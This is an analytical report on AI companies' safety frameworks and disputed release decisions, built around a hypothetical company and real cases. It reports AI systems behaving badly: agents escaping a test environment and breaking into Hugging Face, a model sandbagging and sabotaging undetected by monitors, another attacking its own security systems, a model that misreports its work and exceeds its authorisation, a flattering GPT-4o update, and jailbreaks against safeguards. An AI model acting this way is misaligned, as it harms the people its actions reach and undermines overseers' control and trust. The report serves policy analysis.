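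The rules also give Tarn different reasons to test. Under the first, a small or careless trial suits Tarn, because it will rarely prove a crossing. Under the second, Tarn has to pay for a trial large enough to exclude one. If the central estimate stayed at 1.39, that would take about 330 participants instead of 153. It would probably also take more kinds of task, since part of the uncertainty comes from differences between tasks. The third rule uses the whole estimate and doesn't depend on an arbitrary 95%, but it needs a figure for the loss, which a laboratory trial can't supply. The head of biosecurity and the head of product could agree on the 13% and still reach opposite decisions because they disagree about the loss.

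The 13% depends on the choice of estimate. Hong and colleagues also estimated the effect on the three core tasks together, at 1.32 times with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Applying the same method to that estimate gives about 7%, which leaves the first two decisions unchanged but raises the break-even point of the third to about 13 times the cost. The third rule also assumes that safeguards prevent the whole loss. If they prevented half of it, the break-even point would double. The rule also treats ratios of 2.1 and 5 as equally harmful. No ratio from these laboratory exercises directly measures anyone's ability to make a weapon.

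One of Anthropic's actual thresholds is a doubling in the speed of AI progress caused substantially by automation. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's November 2026 estimate that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Because the interval includes values below and above 2, a company using Tarn's first rule would treat the threshold as uncrossed, and one using the second would treat it as crossed.

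Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic had said in August that it did not believe its models had reached this point. METR's best guess was that AI tools caused about 80% of the speed-up, but Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that figure. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought that the threshold "has already been crossed". Outside readers can see that the estimate is close to 2, but they can't check the evidence about the cause that METR found most convincing.

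### Limiting the risk itself

An explicit limit on risk would at least give a company a reason to prefer one capability threshold to another, so Tarn could explain why it had chosen a doubling and not a tripling. Koessler and colleagues suggest a limit on how many percentage points a release may add to the likelihood that criminals cause a stated amount of damage. A company could estimate each model's risk and compare it with the limit. Or it could use the limit to set a capability threshold. To do so, it would map the ways a model's abilities might lead to harm and find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit.

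The difficulty is estimating the risk. Suppose Tarn will accept at most a one in 10,000 chance per year that its model causes a biological attack that would not otherwise have happened. Everyone at Tarn accepts that the model makes a novice 1.4 times as likely to succeed. The head of product thinks one person a year will try, with a one in 100,000 chance of succeeding without the model. The added risk is then four in a million, well under the limit. The head of biosecurity thinks ten people a year will try, each with a one in 1,000 chance of succeeding without the model. The added risk is then four in a thousand, or 40 times the limit. A better trial would narrow the range around 1.4, but the two estimates differ by a factor of a thousand because the two heads disagree about how many people will try and how capable those people are.

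Intelligence about past plots might narrow this gap. But Koessler and colleagues warn that companies may be tempted to produce artificially low estimates to stay under a fixed limit. Tarn's head of product could bring the risk estimate for almost any model under the limit by assuming fewer attackers, and nobody could easily prove the assumption wrong. Partly for this reason, Koessler and colleagues recommend that risk thresholds inform decisions but not determine them.

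### Compute and perplexity as substitutes

A company can measure something easier than danger, and the simplest option is training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. Two people with the same training records should agree on whether a model qualifies, and a developer can forecast the figure before training begins.

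Compute is a poor guide to what a model can do because developers keep finding ways to build more capable models with the same amount. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the recent acceleration at Anthropic, so a rule based only on compute would have missed it. Koessler and colleagues call compute a "very imperfect proxy" for risk and recommend using it as an initial filter to select models for closer testing. If the filter is cautious, its errors matter less than errors in a final decision.

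OpenAI has proposed using another measure, perplexity, "alongside other evaluations", and considers it the most promising basis for capability thresholds. In the company's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before crossing each threshold.

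Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Testers take the logarithm of the probability it gave to each token that actually came next, average these logarithms over the whole text and reverse the sign to get the log-perplexity. A lower figure means better prediction. A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reported the company's figures in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. They were about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model that solved open problems in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct token a probability of about 37%, and the recent model about 47%.

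Pachocki argues that benchmarks stop being informative within a few generations of models, while progress on perplexity is likely to remain informative. Companies could also use perplexity as a common measure, however much of their research they had automated. He expects further powerful abilities to appear at scores between about 0.68 and 0.70, and wants developers to agree on a first limit and on what they must achieve before passing it.

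Perplexity would not show that a model had crossed a capability threshold. Pachocki writes that nobody could tell beforehand which abilities would appear at which score, and that he does not know what will appear next. A perplexity limit would work more like a speed limit, applying whether or not a particular model is dangerous. That may be justified if the danger is serious and tests for it are unreliable, as with Tarn's second rule, though it would stop some harmless models.

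A perplexity limit would also miss some dangerous models. Pachocki concedes that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in steps before answering, greatly increases ability without improving perplexity. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores despite almost three years of progress between them. Any limit that allowed GPT-4 would have allowed GPT-5.2 or come very close to allowing it. Such a limit would give companies a strong reason to focus on the kinds of training it does not measure. Adding other evaluations would reduce this gap, but those evaluations have the problems that perplexity was supposed to avoid.

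Companies also use different texts and divide them into tokens differently, so their scores are hard to compare. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports this objection from Microsoft's AI chief, and Pachocki lists it himself. OpenAI's figures come from its internal code, which outsiders cannot check, as the Greek outlet Infocom reported on 1 December. An agreed text held by an independent tester could solve much of this, as long as developers kept it out of their training data.

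Even with a shared measure, developers would have to decide where to set the limit and agree on when a company may exceed it. Pachocki has not proposed a number for the limit. OpenAI wants the conditions for the first threshold to focus on how well people can monitor a model's behaviour, and accepts that interpreting the standards will require "some degree of judgment". Two companies could agree that a model had reached 0.70 but disagree about whether its developer could monitor it well enough to continue.

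## Cases where the framework was applied and its meaning disputed

Between May 2025 and September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released several models after concluding that they could not rule out a dangerous ability with the tests they had. Over the same period, critics accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI of breaking their own frameworks. OpenAI, Google and xAI each replied that the rule in question had not applied.

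These cases help identify where a framework's wording left a release decision open, and who then made the decision. There are too few of them to show how often frameworks settle releases, and they attracted attention because the model was unusually capable or because somebody objected. Most of the evidence about the models also comes from the companies that built them.

### Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent

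When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its tests had left the model's biological abilities unclear. The company had not determined that the model crossed its threshold for help with making weapons, but it could no longer make the affirmative case for safety that its policy then required. It therefore applied its level 3 safeguards as a precaution, including classifiers to block help with such weapons and stronger protection of the weights against theft. Anthropic ruled out the need for level 4, and it released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, on the same day under level 2.

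OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and operates a computer for its user. It treated the system as High in biology even though it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had outlined the safeguards in June 2025, when its models were approaching the High threshold. One was a two-stage monitor, in which a fast classifier flags conversations on dangerous topics and a slower model determines whether the user may see the answer.

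In both cases, the rule about doubt determined which safeguards the company had to apply. Staff who thought the model dangerous did not have to convince staff who thought it harmless, because neither side could rule the ability out. The rule also meant that OpenAI did not have to repeat the argument. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the company still treated its GPT-5 models as High in biology the following February, despite mixed test results. The models scored below the median expert on one test of laboratory troubleshooting and above the median expert on another.

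The rule only determines which safeguards apply. Someone who expected Anthropic's classifiers to miss too many dangerous requests could accept the designation and still oppose the release. Each company judged its own safeguards adequate and went ahead with its release on that basis.

### GPT-6 Astra

The level above High in OpenAI's framework is Critical. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many hardened, real-world critical systems (ones whose owners have taken extra care to secure them) and build working exploits for those flaws without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets when given only a general goal. Either capability triggers OpenAI's rule about halting development.

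On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, was Critical. Its evidence was expert opinion and a few days of internal test results. The company let some work on the model continue but paused internal activities that did not meet new security controls, such as isolated test environments. It also began monitoring everything Astra did as an agent so staff could interrupt risky actions.

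A strict reader might object that if OpenAI treats a model that may have reached a risk level as though it had, the company should have halted all work. OpenAI could reply that the halt applies to a model that has reached the level, and that it lasts only until the company has specified its safeguards, which OpenAI was already doing. The precautionary rule works more smoothly when reaching a level requires more safeguards than when it requires a halt, because adding protection to a model that turns out to be harmless is much less disruptive than stopping work on it.

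Further tests soon removed the doubt. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model got a perfect score on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen those flaws in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. On that test, Astra far outperformed the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system. On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra Critical, the first of its models to reach that level.

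OpenAI announced on the same day that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. That judgement needed different evidence, and much of what the company published compared Astra with Sol. In tests using requests designed to get round the models' restrictions on cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% and Sol 59%. OpenAI also gave both models very hard tasks in a simulated setting where they could attack the surrounding security systems instead. Sol attempted such an attack in 56% of tests and Astra in none.

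Astra was also more capable than Sol, so its better refusal rate does not by itself mean less risk. Out of a thousand such requests, Astra would answer 85 and Sol 410. If each answer from Astra were more than about five times as harmful as one from Sol, Astra's total harm would be greater. OpenAI's other safeguards should catch some of these requests, which lowers both totals, but the company would still need to estimate the harm to compare them.

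OpenAI also reported a result that counted against Astra. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published at the release on 3 September, said that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. When testers pushed the model to evade its monitors, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected. OpenAI emphasised that the model did this under instruction and that it was less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions overall. A reader who accepts all of this could still be unsure whether a model that behaves better but is harder to monitor poses more or less risk.

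OpenAI released Astra widely but reduced the risk further by initially limiting the most advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that OpenAI acknowledged this would also prevent some legitimate defensive work, and leaves open whether such precautions will be enough. The framework gave OpenAI the authority to decide that question for this release, and OpenAI did so.

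### The designation of GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI first treated a model as having High cybersecurity capability in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. The company had studied past cyberattacks that caused severe harm and found that each required three skills: finding advanced flaws, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and doing so consistently. It used one test for each skill, and a model had to pass all three to count as High, but passing them did not prove that the model had High capability.

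GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests for the High capability level. It completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, compared with eight for its predecessor. The predecessor had fallen short on consistency, scoring 87% to the new model's 90%, a difference of about three successes across 102 attempts (34 challenges, three attempts each). Irregular, an outside security lab, tested the model on realistic multi-stage scenarios, and it solved none of them. OpenAI concluded that it could not be certain the model had reached High but could not rule it out, so it applied the safeguards for that level.

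The evidence on whether those safeguards sufficed was mixed. Testers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, methods that get past a safeguard on every dangerous request in a sample. They found six, and 14 others that worked on most of the sample. The UK's AI Security Institute developed one in about ten hours that worked on 78% of the requests in a test set, with up to 200 tries at each. OpenAI's monitor also missed about a fifth of the prompts it should have caught in a deliberately difficult set.

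OpenAI decided that these results did not block the release. It argued that jailbreaks are hard to find, that its monitoring could still detect and ban people who used one, and that it could quickly repair any that became public. This argument is reasonable for a model that the company hosts. But a rule that required safeguards to survive 500 hours of expert attack would have stopped the release. A different committee might also have stopped it while applying the same word, "sufficiently".

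### "In conjunction with" long-range autonomy

The public dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex concerned safeguards against misalignment, which OpenAI's framework calls for in addition to safeguards against misuse. They are meant to protect against a model that deceives its developers, sabotages their research or hides what it can do. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks companies' safety policies, argued that the framework requires these safeguards for a model rated High in cybersecurity and that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without them.

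OpenAI read the requirement differently. It wrote in the system card that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous and could suggest that any internal use of a model with High cyber ability required such safeguards. It said it had meant to require them only when a model had that ability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. OpenAI did not believe that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy, so on its reading it did not have to add further safeguards.

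The choice of reading mattered because OpenAI did not claim to have met the stricter one. It monitored its staff's use of the model, but only after the fact, and acknowledged that this would not be adequate for a formal safeguards report on internal use.

Several outsiders denied that the text was ambiguous. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who had read the documents and thought OpenAI was claiming ambiguity to avoid admitting a breach. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* (Gallagher), an article from the Midas Project's side of the dispute, reports that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler also found the wording clear.

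OpenAI knows better than its critics what it meant to write, but it explained this only in the document that accompanied the release, when it had a finished product and an interest in the answer. A legislature can amend a badly drafted law, but it does not usually also decide the case that exposed the mistake. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified the wording before releasing the model. OpenAI had some warning, since in November 2025 it wrote that it expected its models to cross the High cybersecurity threshold "in the near future".

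People who accepted OpenAI's reading could still have disagreed about whether the model had long-range autonomy, because the company had no robust test for it. OpenAI relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project replied that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already led the world on measures of how long a model can work alone. Parts of the system card support the critics. OpenAI wrote that the simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and US government testers saw the model still making progress after tens of hours of analysis. This improvement may still fall short of what OpenAI meant by long-range autonomy, but the card gives no threshold.

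OpenAI also treated two similar uncertainties in opposite ways. It assumed that GPT-5.3-Codex had High cyber ability, although it could not show this, but assumed that the model lacked long-range autonomy, which it could not robustly test. If it had applied the first rule to both, it would probably have had to apply the misalignment safeguards on its own reading of the framework. OpenAI can argue that the evidence differed, because the model had passed every cyber test, while the company's experts had looked for autonomy and not found enough of it. Still, OpenAI chose where to place the burden of proof each time, and that choice decided the outcome.

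No authority appears to have ruled on the dispute. California requires developers to follow their published frameworks, but the state attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation when Nolan asked about the case. Gallagher notes that no independent body resolves such disagreements before a company releases a model. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex and promised to clarify the framework in a later version.

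### The Hugging Face incident

Five months later, OpenAI switched off its production safeguards to test the cyber abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. Agents running on the models escaped from the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July 2026.

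Critics asked whether the models had met the definition of Critical all along, which would have required OpenAI to halt their development. Calvin thought the unreleased model looked "awfully like" one that met it. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has ...* (Nolan, 2026) also quotes Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, who thought a plain reading supported this view but conceded that the language left room for dispute, particularly the phrase "of all severity levels".

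That phrase has at least two possible meanings. It may require a model to produce exploits at every severity level, including the most severe, such as those that give an attacker deep control of an operating system. A model that found only moderate flaws would then not qualify, however many it found. The phrase may instead mean that flaws count whatever their severity, so moderate ones would be enough. The first reading fits the idea of a highest danger level better, but the second is a natural way to read the words.

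The phrase appears only in the first of the two conditions, so critics could try to rely on the second. But comparing the second condition's wording with the incident suggests that it has difficulties of its own.

| Wording of the definition | Why the July models might meet it | Why they might not |
|---|---|---|
| Exploits "of all severity levels" | They exploited at least one previously unknown flaw | The attack may not have included the most severe kinds |
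| "Many hardened real-world critical systems" | They got out of OpenAI's test environment and into another company | Two organisations may not be "many", and neither system is clearly "critical" |
| "Without human intervention" | They worked for days with nobody directing the attack | There is little reason for doubt |
| "Novel strategies" against "hardened targets" | Hundreds of agents coordinated their actions | The test environment may have been badly secured |
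| "Only a high level desired goal" | Nobody gave them a plan for attacking Hugging Face | They had a specific test to complete |

California's later case against OpenAI bears on the fourth row because the state calls the test environment "flawed and exploitable". If that is right, OpenAI was more careless, but the escape is weaker evidence that the models could defeat a hardened target.

The definition also refers to what "a model" can do, but the attack involved two models and hundreds of agents working together. A single agent might have failed. Tarn's threshold had the same gap when novices connected Tarn's model with a competitor's.

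OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether the models were Critical, but its later statements imply that it had decided they were not. In August, it wrote that it had assessed Sol as High and not Critical, and in September it described Astra as the first model it had rated Critical. It also stated that neither the incident nor the attack on Hugging Face had involved Astra. The company paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks after the incident, which is part of what a Critical designation would have required, but it said the pause was to strengthen its security.

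Outsiders can compare the July models with Astra. OpenAI's evidence for the Astra designation included full control of a hardened operating system, close to what Johnston had suggested the phrase might require. However, OpenAI has not explained which part of the definition the July models failed to meet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, another advocacy group, had asked for this explanation if the company thought the incident did not meet the definition.

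A company has a strong motive to avoid a designation that would stop its work. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, as saying it created an "enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous abilities. Karnofsky did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. When the definition is this open to argument, the pressure is a reason to have someone else check a company's judgement, though it is not evidence that OpenAI misjudged its models.

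The incident also revived the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. Johnston argued that models which had attacked another company for days clearly had long-range autonomy, so OpenAI was now required to have the misalignment safeguards under its own reading of the framework. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that, after the attack, OpenAI admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. That admission supports Johnston's complaint about the safeguards but does not settle whether the models were Critical.

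California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The L.A. Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the attorney general, Rob Bonta, had already opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena. The state accuses the company of creating a public nuisance, engaging in unfair or fraudulent business practices, and breaking its own internal policies. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI company has identified.

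The court may have to examine what OpenAI promised, but it could probably decide the case without interpreting the phrase "of all severity levels". It could find that the company had endangered the public or misled people about its safeguards, regardless of the level its models had reached.

### The Mythos risk discussion

In a smaller dispute, critics questioned whether Anthropic had published a document about its Mythos model on time. The policy in force in early 2026 required Anthropic to publish a discussion of how a new model changed its risk analysis when it "publicly" deployed a model significantly more capable than those in its latest risk report. It also required such a discussion within 30 days of Anthropic determining that a model in internal use posed "significant risks above and beyond" those of its public models.

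Anthropic began using Mythos internally on 24 February, and then gave a small group of outside organisations access. Some of them had used the model for several weeks by 7 April, when Anthropic announced it publicly and published its discussion of the risks. Anthropic said that day that it was extending access to more than 40 further organisations.

*Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required*, a post on an online forum, argues that Anthropic probably published the document late. The critic thought that any release outside the company should count as a public deployment. Anthropic's system card had cited the rule about public deployment as the reason for publishing the discussion, although the general public still could not use Mythos. If access for the 40 organisations counted as public, the critic saw no principled reason to exclude the earlier partners' access.

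A commenter replied that "public deployment" naturally means that ordinary people can use a model. On that reading, Mythos was not publicly deployed even on 7 April, so the discussion was not late. The commenter suggested that the passage in the system card might be left over from an earlier draft or plan. Another participant was impatient with this defence and argued that Anthropic should stop making ambiguous commitments if it didn't want people to hold it to them.

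The critic was less sure about the 30-day deadline. It ran from when Anthropic "determines" that an internal model poses significant extra risk, and the policy set no date for making that determination. If Anthropic made it on 24 February, the discussion was due by 25 March. If Anthropic made it after 8 March, or never did, publication on 7 April met the deadline. So people could agree on the deadline's length and still be unable to tell whether Anthropic had missed it.

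They could also disagree about whether the determination was necessary. Anthropic had judged the risk from a misaligned Mythos to be "very low, but higher than for previous models". Such a risk does not qualify as "significant" if the word refers to the total risk, but it may well qualify if the word refers to the increase over earlier models. Anthropic changed the wording on 2 April so that it compared a model with those in an earlier risk report, but by then the earliest possible deadline had passed.

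The dispute did not depend on difficult science. The critic recommended defining public deployment clearly enough that disinterested observers would agree on whether any given release qualified. Anthropic could write such a definition in one sentence. The critic doubted that the delay had much effect on safety, but worried about a company that could not reliably follow its own checklist. The forum discussion ended without a ruling, and no one identified any reply as Anthropic's.

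### Disputes over what a rule covers

Even when a threshold is numerical, people can also dispute whether it applies. xAI, which develops the Grok models, adopted a rule in August 2025 against deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, according to Gallagher, it released a coding model that scored 71.9%. The company argued that the threshold did not apply because the model was for writing software, but it did not dispute the score. Gallagher thought this reasoning was backwards, since a dishonest model may be more dangerous when it can act on a computer than when it only answers questions.

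Google faced a dispute about which changes to a model require new tests. Its framework calls for an evaluation when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026, it updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that spends longer on reasoning. The new version scored 84.6% on a test of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, Google replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. It later said it had done further safety evaluations.

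Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro a week after the update, with a separate report on the model. Gallagher took this as a sign that Deep Think had been running on the newer model all along. Google knew whether this was true, but to settle the question, somebody outside the company would have to see which model Deep Think was running on. Even if Google's account was accurate and the underlying model had not changed, people could still disagree about whether a score more than twice as high was a "material increase". A better definition of the term could settle that disagreement.

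## Cases decided on grounds the framework did not supply

Google and the Midas Project argued over "material increase" because both expected the phrase to decide whether Google had to run new tests. In other release decisions, framework wording hardly mattered. OpenAI and Anthropic have each held back a model without citing a framework rule that required it, and OpenAI once launched an update that had passed its tests, then withdrew it within days.

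### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue almost any text a user gave it. It published a version with 124 million weights but withheld the largest, which had 1.5 billion. No AI company had a safety framework at the time, and OpenAI's charter said only that the company expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing in future. In *Better Language Models and Their Implications* (2019), OpenAI said it feared the model would be used for misleading news articles, impersonation, fake or abusive social media posts, and spam. It called the decision an experiment, admitted it was not sure the decision was right, and promised to discuss it again in six months.

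Many researchers objected. Anima Anandkumar, a machine-learning professor at Caltech, accused the company of spreading fear and making its results impossible to reproduce. Hugh Zhang, in *Dear OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), compared GPT-2 with Photoshop. People had learned to distrust photographs because they knew about photo editing, and he thought they would learn to distrust generated text too if they could see what the model did.

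OpenAI published a larger version in May, another in August and the full model in November. In May it named the considerations behind each step, including how easily people could produce coherent text with each size of model, how soon others were likely to publish something similar, what misuse had already appeared, and how much demand there was for good uses. OpenAI did not say how it weighed these factors, so they did not amount to a rule. Asking what others would soon publish was an early version of the marginal-risk question.

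Informed outsiders reached opposite decisions about releasing copies of GPT-2. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, computer-science graduates of Brown University, trained a full-size copy with about $50,000 of cloud computing and published it in August 2019. They reasoned that others could easily do the same, and that such models were the best tools for detecting generated text. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had announced in June that he would publish a copy, but he dropped the plan after talking to OpenAI and others. He came to think that encouraging researchers to be restrained in later releases mattered more than the danger of this particular model.

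In *GPT-2: 1.5B Release* (2019), OpenAI reported that people surveyed by Cornell researchers rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version published in August. A group at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could retrain the model to write propaganda. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, a rate the company considered too low to rely on alone. But OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Other groups had published larger models by then, but OpenAI wrote that it had kept to its schedule partly to give the field a complete example of a staged release.

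A staged release is good at producing evidence like the Cornell scores, which show how much each step adds to the last. The lack of misuse is harder to interpret, because it could mean that the model was never dangerous, as the critics held, that nine months of warning helped, or that propagandists had not yet tried to use it.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

OpenAI already had an elaborate launch process when it finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. Users soon complained that the model praised almost anything they told it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April, which it could do because it hosted the model.

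The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests before the launch. A small group of users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives some people the new version and others the old one. But some of the experienced staff OpenAI asks to talk to each new model reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with a user. OpenAI had to weigh the good test results against what it called the "subjective flags" of its testers. It launched the update and later called that decision "the wrong call".

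OpenAI had published the current version of its *Preparedness Framework* ten days earlier, but the framework could not have decided the matter. It tracks weapons, hacking and automated AI research, and does not track whether a chatbot flatters its users.

The A/B test would have been misleading even with more users, because people tend to like flattery and the test measured what they liked. OpenAI had also begun training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it thought this had weakened the training signal that had kept flattery in check. The test results and the model were therefore both biased toward flattery, while the testers were judging how the model ought to behave.

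OpenAI changed its launch criteria in response. It promised to treat deception, hallucination, unreliability and personality as possible grounds for blocking a launch, even when nobody could measure them well and the A/B results were good. It added a trial phase for volunteers and began to build tests for sycophancy. That August, OpenAI reported in the GPT-5 system card a sycophancy score of 0.052 for GPT-5, compared with 0.145 for GPT-4o (lower is better).

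If a rule lets testers' impressions block a launch, someone must still decide how strong those impressions have to be. Suppose Tarn employs 20 testers, and each wrongly finds something off in one good update out of 20. If they judge independently, there is a 64% chance that at least one will object to a good update, so letting a single objection block a launch would stop most of Tarn's launches. If Tarn requires three objections, it will block only about one good update in 13, but it will also launch a bad one that only two testers noticed. OpenAI's promise formally gave testers' judgement more weight but did not set a threshold of this kind.

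### Withholding Claude Mythos Preview

A year later, by contrast, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview even though its framework did not require it to. According to the system card, the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic reasoned that this skill would help both people repairing software and people attacking it. To let defenders use the model first, the company offered it to organisations that maintain important software and limited them to cybersecurity work. Early signs of the model's ability had also worried the company enough that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour review of a model's behaviour before staff could use it widely.

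A footnote in the card states that the decision against general release "does not stem from" the requirements of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Anthropic's assessments under the policy support this. The company concluded that catastrophic risks remained low, and it believed that the risk from new kinds of chemical and biological weapons would stay low, "with substantial uncertainty", even if it released the model to everyone.

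A critic can reasonably conclude that the framework missed the main risk. Anthropic spent much of its formal assessment on weapons, sabotage and automated research, then restricted the model because of a danger for which the policy has no threshold. A company with less cautious managers could have complied fully with the same policy and still sold the model to the public.

Anthropic could answer that the policy covers only catastrophic risks, and that a wave of break-ins might be very damaging without being a catastrophe in that sense. But OpenAI and Google DeepMind both consider hacking dangerous enough to need a threshold. OpenAI's Critical level concerns unknown flaws in "hardened" systems, so its staff would at least have had to ask whether a model that had broken into major operating systems and browsers had reached that level. Anthropic's drafters therefore made a different choice from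 other companies when they left out such a threshold.

### The framework as a floor

A defender of Anthropic can instead describe the framework as a set of minimum conditions for release, and say that people should use their judgement once those are met. Similarly, parents may not lend their car to a daughter who fails her driving test, but if she passes, they can still refuse on an icy night. On this view, nothing went wrong in the Mythos decision, because the policy did not forbid general release and Anthropic's managers saw a good reason to refuse it anyway.

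The wording of some frameworks fits this view. OpenAI promises to sufficiently minimize the risks of a model with High capabilities before deploying it, but doesn't promise to deploy it after that. Google DeepMind's wording is more ambiguous, because the company considers the risk acceptable if a model reaches none of the framework's capability levels. A product manager there could argue that such a model doesn't need to pass any other test before release.

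If a framework sets only minimum requirements, it can settle a dispute only when the model fails them, in which case the people who want to withhold it win. If Tarn's model passes, the head of biosecurity can still object that it is good at hacking or that the testers find it strange. The head of product can't answer her by citing the framework, because it shows only that the release is permitted, which she never denied.

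The value of a minimum standard depends on how much it requires. Anthropic's firmest duties under version 3 of its policy are to write and publish risk reports, and a company can do both and still release almost any model. Treating the policy as a minimum standard makes it consistent with the Mythos decision, but most of the protection came from the managers' judgement. Employees who wanted a wider release, perhaps because small software firms need defensive tools too, had no threshold to cite, and neither did anyone who thought that even the partners should not have the model.

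Anthropic also did not have to state what would end the restriction. In 2019, OpenAI had at least set a date for reconsidering its decision on GPT-2. Anthropic wrote only that its findings would inform the release of later models and their safeguards.

### Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. It had planned to launch the model in October as the successor to GPT-6 Astra. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that OpenAI's tests found the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back.

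Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its scope and authorisation, and on how it told users about its work. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model had become less prone to "laziness", or giving up when a task gets difficult. OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. A model that finds a folder locked can stop and report the problem or look for another way in, and training it not to give up may make it more likely to keep looking.

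It is unclear whether this bar is part of the *Preparedness Framework*. In the reported remarks, Jain did not cite a clause. OpenAI wrote in November only that it holds back models such as GPT-6.1 Astra when it needs more time "to meet our safety standards". The decision could be linked to the framework, which calls for safeguards against models that deceive their developers. OpenAI could have found that a model that misreports its work left the risk insufficiently minimized, but it does not appear to have publicly explained the decision that way.

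Several other standards might have been the source of the bar, but none clearly matches:

- After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI strengthened what it called its "alignment training and thresholds". It introduced them as part of making its training systems more secure.
- OpenAI also adopted an alignment evaluation that could block a model in the Astra class, but this takes place before staff use a model internally.
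- The day after the decision became public, the company issued guidelines for training models safely. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that these cover one stage of training and exclude deployment, and that OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify them.
- The promise that OpenAI made after the GPT-4o episode comes closest in substance, because it named deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a launch. Jain's reported remarks do not mention it.

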